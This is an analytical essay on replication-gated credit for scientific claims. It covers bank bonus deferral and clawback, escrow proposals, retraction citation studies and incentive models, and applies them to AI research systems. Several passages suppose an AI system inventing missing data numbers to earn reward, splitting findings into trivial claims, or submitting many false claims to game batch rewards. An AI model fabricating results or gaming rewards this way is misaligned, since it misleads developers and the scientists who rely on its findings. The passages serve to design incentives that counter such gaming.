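If the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the employer should pay on the date that maximizes I(*t*) × e^(−*rt*), where *r*, the yearly cost of delaying pay, is the difference between the worker's and the employer's yearly discount rates. The employer should wait until the yearly percentage growth in the evidence, I(*t*), falls to *r*.

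Suppose careful work costs an author $10,000 in extra effort. Nobody ever refutes a careful claim, but each year other scientists refute 30 percent of the careless claims that haven't yet been refuted. The author values a payment due in a year at 90 percent of its amount, while the funder doesn't discount future payments. The funder pays the bonus only if nobody has refuted the claim by the time the payment is due.

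| Bonus paid after | Careless claims refuted by then | Value of $1 to the author today | Smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | $0.90 | $37,000 |
| 2 years | 51% | $0.81 | $24,200 |
| 3 years | 66% | $0.73 | $20,900 |
| 4 years | 76% | $0.66 | $20,100 |
| 5 years | 83% | $0.59 | $20,400 |

A four-year delay is cheapest, though three years is nearly as good. If scientists refuted 70 percent of the remaining careless claims each year, the best delay would be two years and the bonus would fall to about $13,600. The right delay therefore depends on how quickly scientists in a field find errors.

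Workers with good offers elsewhere may need two payments, an early one to make the job attractive and a late one that depends on the evidence. This resembles the proposal to give part of the credit at submission. Workers who dislike risk should receive payments on more dates, with a higher standard for the later ones.

### How people respond

In *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019) tested malus and a bonus cap, but not clawback, in a laboratory experiment. Participants first chose how to invest an imaginary inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. They then acted as investment managers and could earn real bonuses. One group received a share of any gain, a second received the same share up to a cap, and a third, the malus group, received the share only if the investment also survived the next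 period.

The groups with malus or a cap chose high-risk investments less often than the group with neither. But when participants also had to reach a high performance target to get any bonus, all three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. In a later experiment with 253 people, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that malus also worked less well when bonuses depended on beating other participants. Scientists often compete for a few posts, so malus might have a weaker effect on them than the simplest version of the experiment suggests.

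Malus did not seem to discourage effort. In a task where participants could do arithmetic to reveal more investment options, 7 percent of the malus group attempted no calculations, compared with 9 percent of the group without restrictions and nearly 20 percent of the group with a cap. These experiments had small stakes, so they are only a rough guide to how people behave in their careers.

Banks seem to have paid staff more to compensate them for waiting longer for their bonuses. In *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) studied six large UK banks before and after a 2016 rule that lengthened deferral for some senior staff. Total pay rose more for those staff than for their colleagues, and the share of bonuses that banks deferred voluntarily fell more. Sakalauskaite and Harris caution that the affected staff were also more senior, which could explain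 some of the difference.

Banks can also undo a pay rule by changing parts of the contract it doesn't cover. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, shareholders want too much risk because they expect the government to rescue the bank, so they redesign pay to encourage risk-taking. Moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only when staff have good offers elsewhere, and very long deferral always backfires. A university that wants more papers could similarly respond to delayed prizes by paying larger bonuses for publication.

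Clawback can also change how people cheat. *Substitution between real and accruals-based earnings management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studied companies that had adopted clawback voluntarily. These companies manipulated accounting estimates less, which might force them to correct their accounts and trigger a clawback. But they did more to raise short-term profits through business decisions, such as cutting research spending. Such decisions break no accounting rule, but they can harm a company more than a misleading estimate.

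Enforcement is another weakness. *Clawback enforcement heterogeneity and the horizon of executive pay* notes that powerful managers can resist the correction that would trigger a clawback. Scientists would have a similar reason to fight a retraction if it cost them money.

### Escrow for research findings

The closest research equivalent is a proposal from Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, imagine a market in which AI systems and people buy and sell research. It would check findings in four steps:

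1. An AI system publishes a finding that starts to earn royalties. A smart contract, which is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, locks some of the money in escrow.
2. The market offers an independent laboratory a bounty for trying to replicate the finding. Specialized AI auditors can design the tests.
3. A random draw assigns the auditors, who don't know who made the claim or what other auditors have found.
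4. If the laboratory gets the result again, the contract releases the rest of the money. If it doesn't, the market notifies everyone who has built on the finding.

Auditors who agree to pass a false claim and split the money would lose reputation, permissions and a stake their institution had deposited. Blind assignment makes such deals harder, but it doesn't help if the auditors share the author's errors.

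This proposal has not been tried, and it leaves open how much money to hold and for how long. The contract also depends on reports of what happened in the laboratory, and a false report could release the money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest instruments that cryptographically sign their readings. They acknowledge that someone could still fool a sensor or substitute a different compound, so the market would also need monitoring for both.

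Escrow is also limited because most findings earn no royalties to put in it. *Towards a scientific blockchain framework for reproducible data analysis* (2017) instead proposes that authors pay a deposit, which they get back if enough verifiers agree that the study is reproducible. But authors then need money before they start. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a similar deposit, which they propose for institutions that sell negative results, would favor those that can afford to lock up money for a long time.

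### Rosenblatt's refund

In 2016 Michael Rosenblatt, then chief medical officer of the drug company Merck, suggested that universities give companies a full or partial refund when research behind a joint project can't be reproduced. *Big Pharma, "Money-Back Guarantees," and Academic Freedom* (Reichman, 2016) quotes Rosenblatt's estimate that a company spends $500,000 to $2 million trying to reproduce the original experiments. Rosenblatt hoped a refund would make academics bring forward only data they trusted.

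Many people reacted angrily, partly because a headline presented the idea as a demand from Merck. deevybee (2016) points out in *Would paying by results improve reproducibility?* that Rosenblatt was giving a personal opinion and presented the idea as worth piloting. Under his proposal, companies would also give universities extra money for more reliable methods, including replication before a project began.

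Reichman asks who would check a company's report that a result had failed, since the company would get its money back. This is a strong objection, but an independent replicator could do the checking. Repayment is a harder problem because the university will usually have spent the money on salaries and equipment. A university business executive whom Reichman quotes doubted that many public universities had the funds, or even the legal authority, to guarantee a refund. Putting the last part of the payment in escrow would avoid the need for a refund, but the university would have to cover its costs while it waited.

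### What holding back 60 percent achieves

Suppose a funder pays 40 percent of the reward at submission and the other 60 percent after three years if the claim has replicated. As before, true claims pass 90 percent of the time and false ones 5 percent. The author again values a payment due in a year at 0.9 of its amount, so a payment due in three years is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. As a share of full immediate pay, the claims are worth

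true claim: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.79

false claim: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.729 = 0.42

| Share held back | True claim | False claim | False claims worth as much as one true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.23 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 0.66 | 0.04 | 18 |

If a funder holds back 60 percent of the reward, an author who can produce two false claims in the time it takes to produce one true claim still earns more from the false ones. Holding back the full reward makes it much harder to earn more this way, but an AI research system might produce more than 18 careless claims for each careful one. In that case, the developer would also have to limit submissions or charge for them.

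The wait reduces the value of honest authors' reward by about a fifth. To make up for this, the funder would have to raise the full reward by 26 percent, or by 52 percent if it held back the whole amount. Faster replication would reduce the loss, and if it took 12 weeks, a true claim would be worth 0.88 of the full reward even with everything held back. An AI system doesn't need its reward to live on, so its developer can hold back all of it without making up for the wait.

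Clawback could help if the funder managed to recover the money. Suppose the funder holds back 60 percent and also recovers the first 40 percent whenever a claim fails. A true claim is then worth 0.76 and a false one 0.14, so an author would need more than five false claims to earn as much as from one true claim. If the funder recovered the money only half the time, fewer than three would be enough.

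### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank can usually tell when it has lost money on a loan, but whether a claim has replicated depends much more on the rule for judging it. In *The Solution to Science's Replication Crisis* (2016), Knuteson proposes an exchange that holds money from both the buyer and the seller of a scientific finding and lets the buyer decide whether the finding was correct. Knuteson relies on the exchange's incentives to keep the buyer honest, but a neutral judge applying a rule agreed in advance would be safer.

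Banks also pay a deferred bonus unless something goes wrong, whereas DeepMind's escrow pays in full only if a replication succeeds. The difference matters when most claims are never checked. Suppose the funder withholds 60 percent of the reward and checks a fifth of the claims. If it releases the withheld money for unchecked claims, a true claim is worth 0.83 and a false one 0.75. If it keeps that money, they are worth 0.48 and 0.40. Authors receive far less under the second rule, but a true claim has the same advantage over a false one under both. The funder can increase that advantage only by checking more claims or by raising the stakes on those it checks.

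A funder can't delay the reputation that comes with publication, but an online system can make a formal score depend on later checks. In *Traxia* (2026), a proposed publishing system for AI agents, an agent can stake reputation on a piece of work. It loses points if the work is retracted and gains points if it proves reproducible enough. If half of a human author's reward is reputation that arrives at once, a false claim is still worth 0.52 and a true one 0.83, even when the funder holds back all the money. How often scientists lose reputation later, when a claim fails, is a separate question.

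The wait would also be hardest on junior researchers. A banker with a £1 million bonus still gets £532,000 at once, on top of a salary. A postdoc with no savings and a two-year contract might value a payment due in a year at 0.6 of its amount. With 60 percent held back for three years, a true claim would then be worth 0.52 of the full reward to the postdoc, and a false one 0.41. The rule would take away almost half the value of the postdoc's reward for a true claim while giving little extra reason to be careful.

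A university could advance the money, or investors could buy a share of the future payment, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest for research whose value takes years to emerge. But a researcher who has sold the whole payment loses nothing if the claim fails. A funder could instead hold back only prizes and large grants to established scientists, and leave salaries and early-career grants alone. UK rules similarly let banks exempt staff who earn up to £660,000 if bonuses make up no more than a third of their pay.

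## Whether retractions and failed replications remove credit

A funder or developer could give credit for every claim immediately and take it away from the ones that fail, instead of delaying credit. Science already works roughly like this. Authors receive credit when they publish, and they should lose some of it if a replication fails or the journal retracts (formally withdraws) the paper. Researchers have measured how much credit authors actually lose, mostly by counting citations.

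### Citations after a failed replication

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and social science in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. Much of this gap existed before the replications, perhaps because reviewers accept weaker evidence for a more interesting result. The change afterward is better evidence of whether a failed replication removes credit. The gap, about 16 citations a year, narrowed by only about one, which could easily be chance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read later papers that cited the failed ones, and only 12 percent acknowledged the failure.

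Two other studies tracked citations to papers replicated in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, examined 95 of the replications and found little sign that they affected citations. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, examined 98 articles and found that a failed replication reduced citations by an estimated 5 to 9 percent compared with a successful one, a difference that could not be distinguished from zero. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

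Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, started with 204 replicated papers in economics, 111 of which had negative replications. They matched as many as they could with unreplicated papers that had similar citation histories. Over the next three years, papers with negative replications were cited no less than papers with positive or mixed ones. Replicated papers gained 0.5 to 2 extra citations a year, possibly because the replication drew attention to them. Most of the matched papers had few citations, so the result may not apply to highly cited ones.

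Only the study with the most failed replications found a clear fall in citations. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate, up to the end of 2022. They estimated how many citations each paper would have received without the failure by modeling how citations to these papers changed with age, without a comparison group of other papers. Average citations fell from 24.1 to 20.8, or 14 percent. The loss grew by about 4 to 11 percent a year, depending on the model, so it could eventually be much larger. Connor told Times Higher Education, in *Papers that fail to replicate ‘less likely to be cited’*, that news of a failed replication probably spreads slowly.

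These results are fairly close. A fall of 5 to 9 percent is not far from 14 percent, and 98 papers may be too few to distinguish a fall that small from zero. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only about a year of citations after the most recent of their three projects, which is too short to detect a slow decline. Clark and colleagues' figure may be too high, because they compared papers that failed to replicate with those same papers' earlier citations. Their figure therefore includes the effect of anything else that turned psychologists away from older work in those years, such as growing distrust of small samples. Von Hippel avoids much of this problem by comparing failed papers with ones that replicated.

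Authors may also overlook a replication that is one of a hundred in a large project. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) therefore examines four prominent failed replications in psychology, with samples 23 to 211 times larger than the originals. One concerned ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Before the replication, 79 percent of citations to the classic 1998 study were favorable, and afterward 77 percent were. In 2019, only 18 percent of the articles citing the original also cited the replication. The response was stronger for a 1988 study of whether facial expressions influence emotions. Favorable citations fell from 88 to 78 percent, and in 2019, 41 percent of the articles citing the original also cited the replication.

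Across all the cases, 60 articles cited the original study favorably even though they also cited its replication. About half gave a reason. An author can have good grounds for trusting an original study over its replication, but readers can't judge those grounds unless the author states them.

### Citations after a retraction

Retractions reduce citations far more than failed replications do. Coupé and Reed describe two studies in which retracted biomedical papers received 65 and 69 percent fewer citations a year than similar papers. In *Does Science Self-Correct?*, mattsclancy writes that retracted papers in the first study received 45 percent as many citations as the comparison papers within a year, and eventually 20 percent.

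It is less clear how many of the remaining citations come from people who don't know about the retraction. In a sample of 20 retracted papers from the same study, most later citations either seemed to come from authors who knew about the retraction or did not build on the findings. But EASE's *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025), which summarizes a newer study of highly cited scientists, reports that authors often cite retracted papers unknowingly. AI tools may not solve this problem, since chatbots were unreliable at picking out retracted papers from a list in a test described in Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*.

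Journals retract very few papers, about one in 10,000 by an estimate from the 2010s, although the rate has been rising. They generally retract a paper only for misconduct or an error serious enough to invalidate its conclusions. About half of the papers that SCORE tested failed to replicate, so most failures never lead to retraction, the one penalty that clearly reduces citations.

### Misconduct and honest error

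A retraction can also reduce the credit authors get for their other papers. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that citations to an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 percent a year compared with similar papers. Authors who had reported the error themselves had no such loss.

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) compared 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a paper retracted with 759 who had published in the same journals at the same time. To separate the author's reputation from that of the research topic, it counted only citations to earlier papers on other subjects. These citations fell by about 10 percent, and the fall seemed to be permanent. It was 17.6 percent after misconduct and 8.2 percent after an honest mistake.

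Azoulay and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of reputation. Let *p* be the probability that other scientists assign to an author being reliable, and let α be how many times more often unreliable authors have such a retraction than reliable ones. After the retraction, the probability becomes

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α)

Suppose the probability *p* that an author is reliable is 80 percent. If unreliable authors make a certain kind of mistake twice as often as reliable ones, a retraction for it lowers *p* to 67 percent. If they commit fraud ten times as often, a retraction for fraud lowers *p* to 29 percent. For a single failed replication, the ratio α is probably not far above 1, because careful researchers' claims fail too. On this view, other scientists are right not to think much less of the author after one failure, but they should still stop relying on the claim.

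The milder treatment of honest mistakes is useful because authors are often the first to doubt their own results. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* describes a project that collected psychologists' statements about findings they no longer trusted. Researchers often lose confidence in their findings but rarely say so publicly. Revoking all credit for an admitted error would give them another reason to keep quiet, so a developer should take back less credit from a system that reports its own mistake.

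### Senior and junior authors

Azoulay and colleagues found that, among medical faculty, misconduct hurt eminent scientists more than their less distinguished peers, while honest mistakes hurt both groups about equally. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2013) found that eminent coauthors lost few citations. These findings are compatible because Azoulay and colleagues compared established scientists on different papers, while Jin, Jones and colleagues compared coauthors on the same retracted paper, many of whom were students or postdocs. An eminent professor may therefore lose more than a less eminent professor would, and still lose much less than a student who worked on the same paper.

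Junior authors are also more likely to stop publishing. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, studied 14,579 authors whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9 percent had stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Many students publish once and leave anyway, so the researchers matched 2,743 of these authors with others who had similar careers but no retraction. Those with a retraction still left earlier, and the difference was larger when the retraction attracted more attention online. Authors whose papers were retracted for misconduct or plagiarism left around the time of the retraction more often than those whose papers were retracted for mistakes.

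In the five years after a retraction, authors who continued to publish kept more of their collaborators and gained more new ones than similar authors without a retraction, although the collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive. In *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, Sharma and Mukherjee (2023) examined 5,972 retracted papers and found little change in collaboration.

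Some of the penalty may fall on people who had nothing to do with the retracted paper. Coupé and Reed cite a study led by Azoulay in which related papers lost 5 to 10 percent of their citations. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found no such effect on related papers or on the authors' other collaborators. If the effect is real, it may partly reflect sensible caution about a field, but it is a poor way to take credit from the person responsible.

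### Credit already turned into jobs and money

Scientists can stop citing a paper at any time, but its author may already have used its citations to win a job, a grant or a prize. A later drop in citations doesn't reverse those decisions or give the job to the candidate who was turned down.

Azoulay and colleagues describe two cases in which scientists lost more than citations. Charles Glueck, a leading cholesterol researcher, had to resign from the University of Cincinnati's medical school after the National Institutes of Health censured him for misconduct in 1987. He never received funding from the agency again, but he found another research post and was still active in 2014. Scott Reuben, an anesthesiologist convicted of health care fraud over his clinical trials, went to prison for six months and had to pay more than $400,000 in fines and restitution.

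Glueck lost a post and future grants, which is different from having to repay past grants. In Reuben's case a court ordered repayment, but only after a criminal conviction. An honest author whose claim fails to replicate has broken no rule, so a university or funder would have little basis for taking back a post or a grant. The studies of failed replications measured only citations, so they can't show whether any university or funder has tried.

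### Paying first or waiting

Suppose each of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example appears in its own paper, which would otherwise receive 20 citations a year for 14 years. After seven years, replicators test all the claims, and as before, 95 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the true ones fail. If a failure reduces a paper's later citations by 14 percent, as in Clark and colleagues' study, the paper loses 7 percent of its total. If it reduces them by 65 percent, as a retraction might, the paper loses about a third. The table counts the full 280 citations as one unit of credit.

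| Rule | Credit for false claims | Credit for true claims | Share going to false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once and never correct | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Later citations fall by 14% | 653 | 298 | 69% |
| Later citations fall by 65% | 484 | 290 | 63% |
| Pay only after a successful check | 35 | 270 | 11% |

Testing the claims sooner would help. If the checks took place after one year and citations then fell by 65 percent, false claims would receive 51 percent of the credit. That is still far more than they would receive under replication-gated credit, even though the example assumes that someone checks every paper.

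Revoking credit has an advantage for honest authors because they don't have to wait, and the 30 true claims that wrongly fail keep most of their credit. If a funder could recover everything it had paid, authors would end up with the same amount under either rule, but recovering money is hard, as it is with bank clawback. For human researchers, the evidence favors withholding the credit that a funder controls, such as a prize, rather than relying on later citations to correct a mistake.

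### Correcting a training reward

The developer of an AI research system can correct a reward more easily than scientists can correct a reputation, because the developer keeps a record of every reward and can change an entry from 1 to 0. But if the developer has already trained the system on the original reward, changing the record doesn't undo the training.

Suppose a system with a gap in its data either reruns the experiment or invents the missing number, and at first does each half of the time. A score θ determines the probability of inventing the number, which is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so θ starts at 0. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, rewarding a choice changes its score by

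reward × (1 − current probability of that choice)

1. The system invents a number and receives a reward of 1. The score rises by 0.5, and the probability of inventing a number rises to 62 percent.
2. Over the next 12 weeks, the system earns rewards for other invented numbers, and the probability reaches 90 percent.
3. The first claim fails its replication, and the developer applies a reward of −1 to the original choice. The score falls by only 0.1, and the probability drops from 90 to 89 percent.

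The penalty is as large as the reward but undoes only a fifth of its effect, because the system has changed in the meantime. Similarly, if the negative rewards that correct forecast-based rewards arrive months late, they can make the total reward right without reversing what the system learned. A larger penalty could bring the score back to 0, but in a real model this would not restore the original system, because the same weights affect many other behaviors.

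To undo the reward properly, the developer would have to restore a version of the system saved before the reward and repeat the training since then, which could be 12 weeks' worth, with the correct reward. The restored system would also make different choices, so the developer could not simply reuse the records of the later work.

Withholding a training reward is therefore safer than planning to revoke it. Saved versions of the model are still worth keeping, because a claim can pass its first check, earn a reward and then fail a better check a year later.

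## Drift toward claims that are cheap to replicate

A researcher or AI system that earns credit only for replicated claims can earn more credit by working more carefully, or by choosing questions whose answers are nearly certain and take few resources to test. The second approach raises the replication rate but makes the research less useful.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists analyze this problem with the multitask model, which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In the model, a worker divides limited time between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. For example, if a teacher's pay depends on test scores, the teacher will spend more time on the tested basic skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

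Suppose the measurement is exact and the worker would do some of the unmeasured task anyway. The model's formula for the best bonus per unit of measured work then reduces to

bonus = value of the measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

If a unit of easily replicated research is worth 1 and displaces 0.6 units of other research worth 1.5 each, the best bonus is 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. In the model, a fixed wage with no bonus is best when the unmeasured task is essential and competes directly for the worker's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why home remodeling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, since builders might hurry and do worse work.

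A fixed reward would not work for training an AI system, because training can't reinforce one behavior over another if both earn the same reward. But the developer can give replication less weight and reward other qualities too.

This distortion comes from what the measure leaves out, and from worthless work that raises it. When Wells Fargo pushed its branch managers to meet sales goals, some opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. An AI research system could similarly split one finding into ten tiny claims, each almost certain to replicate. Delay does not cause the distortion. In the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that the best pay scheme uses late information if it reveals something new about the worker's effort.

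### A safe claim and an ambitious one

Suppose a system can make a safe claim (A) or an ambitious claim (B), and neither is worth anything unless it replicates.

| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to produce | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of replicating | 95% | 40% |
| Value if it replicates | 1 | 10 |
| Reward per unit of cost, if every submitted claim earns 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Reward per unit of cost, if every replicated claim earns 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
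| Reward per unit of cost, if replicated claims earn their value | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Equal rewards at submission already favor A by four to one. Delaying the reward until replication increases this to nine and a half to one, because B fails to replicate more often. Rewards proportional to value correctly favor B by a small margin.

Suppose the system has 1,000 units to allocate and at first splits them equally between the two types, making 500 A claims and 125 B claims. About 84 percent of its claims replicate, for a total value of 975. If equal rewards then lead it to make only A claims, 95 percent replicate and the total value is 950. This loss is small, but the system would make the same choice if each B claim were worth 50, and the total value would then fall from 2,975 to 950. A developer who tracked only the replication rate would see an improvement.

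### Models of how research methods spread

Methods can also get worse without anyone deliberately lowering their standards. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 labs testing hypotheses, only one in ten of which is true. Labs publish positive results, and a lab that puts less effort into each study finishes more studies but gets more false positives. The most successful labs have "child" labs that inherit their methods, with small random changes.

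Effort fell steadily in these simulations. Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, with a penalty for each failed replication equal to 100 times the reward for a new result. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Some careless labs escaped detection by luck, and they had the highest scores and the most descendants.

This model gives labs credit at publication and penalizes them later, so it doesn't test withholding credit until a claim replicates. But we can use its formulas to calculate what would happen if replicators checked every positive result before the lab received any credit. As before, true claims pass 90 percent of the time and false ones 5 percent. The table shows the results for 1,000 rounds.

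| | Careful lab (effort 75 out of 100) | Careless lab (effort 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims submitted | 78 | 680 |
| False claims submitted | 28 | 600 |
| Claims paid | 46 | 102 |
| Net reward if each submission costs 0.2 | 31 | −34 |

The careless lab earns more than twice as much because it tests more hypotheses and relies on replicators to identify which results hold up. A submission fee of a fifth of the reward would reverse this. However, if claims A and B carry the same reward, that fee would also increase A's advantage over B from 9.5 to 15 times, because B would incur the fee more often without earning a reward. A developer who charges for submissions should therefore also offer larger rewards for valuable claims.

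In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from *The natural selection of bad science* using its written description, without consulting the original code. Most results matched. The one exception came from a coding error in the original program, which let labs inherit a greater tendency to replicate other labs' work but prevented that tendency from affecting what they did. With the error corrected, labs switched almost entirely to low-effort replications for a time, because replications were always publishable. They returned to new research once their standards had fallen far enough to make it more profitable. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction and kept their conclusion. The new result suggests that giving credit for replications without checking their quality can also reward careless work.

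Other versions of the model gave more hopeful results. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, added auditors who examine a lab's whole record and close the lab if its false-positive rate is in the worst third. Auditing about 2 percent of papers prevented the collapse in 95 percent of simulations, but most of the benefit came from an assumption that audited labs' parents and children become more careful. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) let labs use theory to choose more promising hypotheses. Replication alone still didn't produce good science in this model, but combined with theory it helped keep standards high.

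Competition to publish first can also push scientists toward smaller studies. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates scientists who choose a sample size, where larger samples take longer and leave more time for a rival to publish. Rewarding priority led to smaller samples over the generations. The effect was weaker when finishing second earned more credit or when each study had a higher fixed start-up cost. Hill and Stein likewise found evidence of rushed work in structural biology, where scientists in the most competitive races finished two months faster, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

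In these simulations, methods spread by imitation or inheritance. *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* (Heesen, 2018) instead assumes that scientists choose rationally, and finds that rewards for speed and impact still lead them to sacrifice reproducibility. Replication-gated credit would weaken this incentive by making unreliable work less rewarding. But if the first to submit a claim gets all the credit once it replicates, scientists still have a reason to hurry.

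### Why researchers avoid risk

A rule that discourages carelessness may encourage too much caution, and vice versa. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, model researchers who choose both how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. The scientific community sees only the results, so when a project produces nothing, it can't tell whether the researcher was lazy or took a risk and was unlucky. Rewarding only successful projects encourages hard work but discourages risk.

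In their main example, effort *e* and risk *r* both range from 0 to 1. A project produces a publishable result with probability *e*(1 − *r*), and the average value of such a result is *r*. Average productivity is therefore

*e* × *r* × (1 − *r*)

Productivity is highest, at 0.25, with full effort and a risk of one half. But researchers dislike uncertain incomes, so the reward scheme they prefer spreads credit more evenly and leads to less risk and effort. Productivity then falls to about 0.203, a loss of 19 percent. Much larger rewards for major discoveries could reverse this loss, but would leave the researchers worse off.

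Rewarding every publishable result equally would be far worse in this example. Researchers would choose a risk of 0 because it gives the best chance of success, and all their results would be worthless.

Gross and Bergstrom also show that the conflict disappears if the community can observe effort, because it can then reward hardworking researchers whether or not they succeed. This is encouraging for AI research, since a developer can inspect a system's logs. Very uneven rewards also don't cause an AI system financial hardship.

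### When late rewards encourage boldness

Some economists argue that late rewards make people bolder. In a 2011 paper, Gustavo Manso modeled a worker who can use a familiar method or explore a new one that will probably fail. He found that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for success later.

A two-year example with invented numbers shows why. A familiar method has a 50 percent chance of success each year. A new method has a 30 percent chance in the first year. If it succeeds, it has a 90 percent chance in the second. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the familiar method. The funder wants someone to try the new method because others could use it for years if it works.

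| Payment rule | Familiar method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a success in either year | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 for a success in the second year only | 1.00 | 1.24 |

Under the first rule, exploring loses the researcher money on average. Under the second, an early failure costs nothing, and what the researcher learns from it can help them earn money later.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso looked for this effect among life scientists in a study also published in 2011. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and its first review is fairly lenient. NIH grants are usually shorter, fund a particular project and are harder to renew after a failure. The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards, adjusting for differences in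 their previous careers.

HHMI funding increased scientists' output by an estimated 39 percent, and the number of their papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, which suggests they took more risks. But HHMI chose its scientists for their promise and gave them generous funding, so its tolerance of failure may not explain the whole difference.

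Replication-gated credit is delayed, but it doesn't tolerate failure in this way. Like the first rule in the example, it pays only for successful claims, though it pays later. HHMI's scientists have a salary and research funds while they explore, and reviewers judge several years of their work together. A researcher who earns nothing for a claim until it replicates has a stronger reason to choose safe claims.

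A developer could come closer to HHMI's approach by judging a batch of claims by its best result. With 20 units available, a system could make 20 A claims or five B claims. The best A claim would be worth 1, while the five B claims would have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one success worth 10. But a system could exploit this by submitting many false claims. If each had a 5 percent chance of passing, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 would pass.

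### Claims that nobody can cheaply repeat

Some valuable work is too expensive or slow to replicate. Training a leading AI model can cost more than $100 million, so few people would repeat a run to confirm that one change to the training method helped. A replicator can test the finished model and inspect the logs, but can't tell from these whether another seed would have produced the same improvement. Smaller runs are a cheaper way to test the change, but its effect may differ at full scale. The developer could give partial credit if the smaller runs succeed and the rest if the change also helps in the next large model. But if that model contains many other changes, it will be hard to tell which ones helped.

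Tomašev and colleagues note that particle physics experiments may need facilities that take years to build, and they expect AI to speed up research most in fields where computers can check the results. Rewarding only replicated claims would probably widen the gap between those fields and ones like particle physics, because an AI system that can choose its field would choose one where checks are quick and cheap.

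Replicators can't repeat a study that follows children for 30 years within a normal wait for credit, but they may be able to test the same claim in a similar existing study. Romero mentions anthropology and paleontology as fields where replication is sometimes impractical and suggests that different fields may need different reward systems.

Conceptual arguments may have no experiment to repeat. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research from conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate because experiments and formal proofs provide less feedback. For example, a researcher might argue that a safety test will stop working once models can recognize it. A replicator could check whether current models recognize the test, but not whether the argument holds for models that don't yet exist.

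Expert readers can look for flaws in such an argument, but several readers who find it convincing may share the same mistaken intuition. If replication were the only reward, an AI system working on alignment would produce many experiments that improve a safety score and little work on whether the score measures safety. Carlsmith suggests that automated empirical research could help people evaluate conceptual work, but a developer would have to reward that use.

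### Remedies and how to game them

Rewarding claims in proportion to their value is the most direct remedy. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) found that larger rewards for risky successes made risk-taking more likely to spread, but it also raises the problem of identifying which work had been risky. Value is also hard to judge. If an author persuades the judge that A claims are worth 2 instead of 1, those claims earn 1.90 per unit of cost and again beat B claims. The developer should therefore have someone other than the author set the value before anyone knows the result of the check.

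Larger rewards also make false claims more profitable, so the most valuable claims need the strictest checks. Suppose a system can invent a false B claim for 0.25 units, and the claim has a 5 percent chance of passing. With a reward of 10, the false claim earns an average of 2.0 per unit of cost, twice as much as an honest B claim. Requiring a second independent success reduces this to 0.1, while honest B claims still earn 0.9 if 90 percent of those that pass once pass again.

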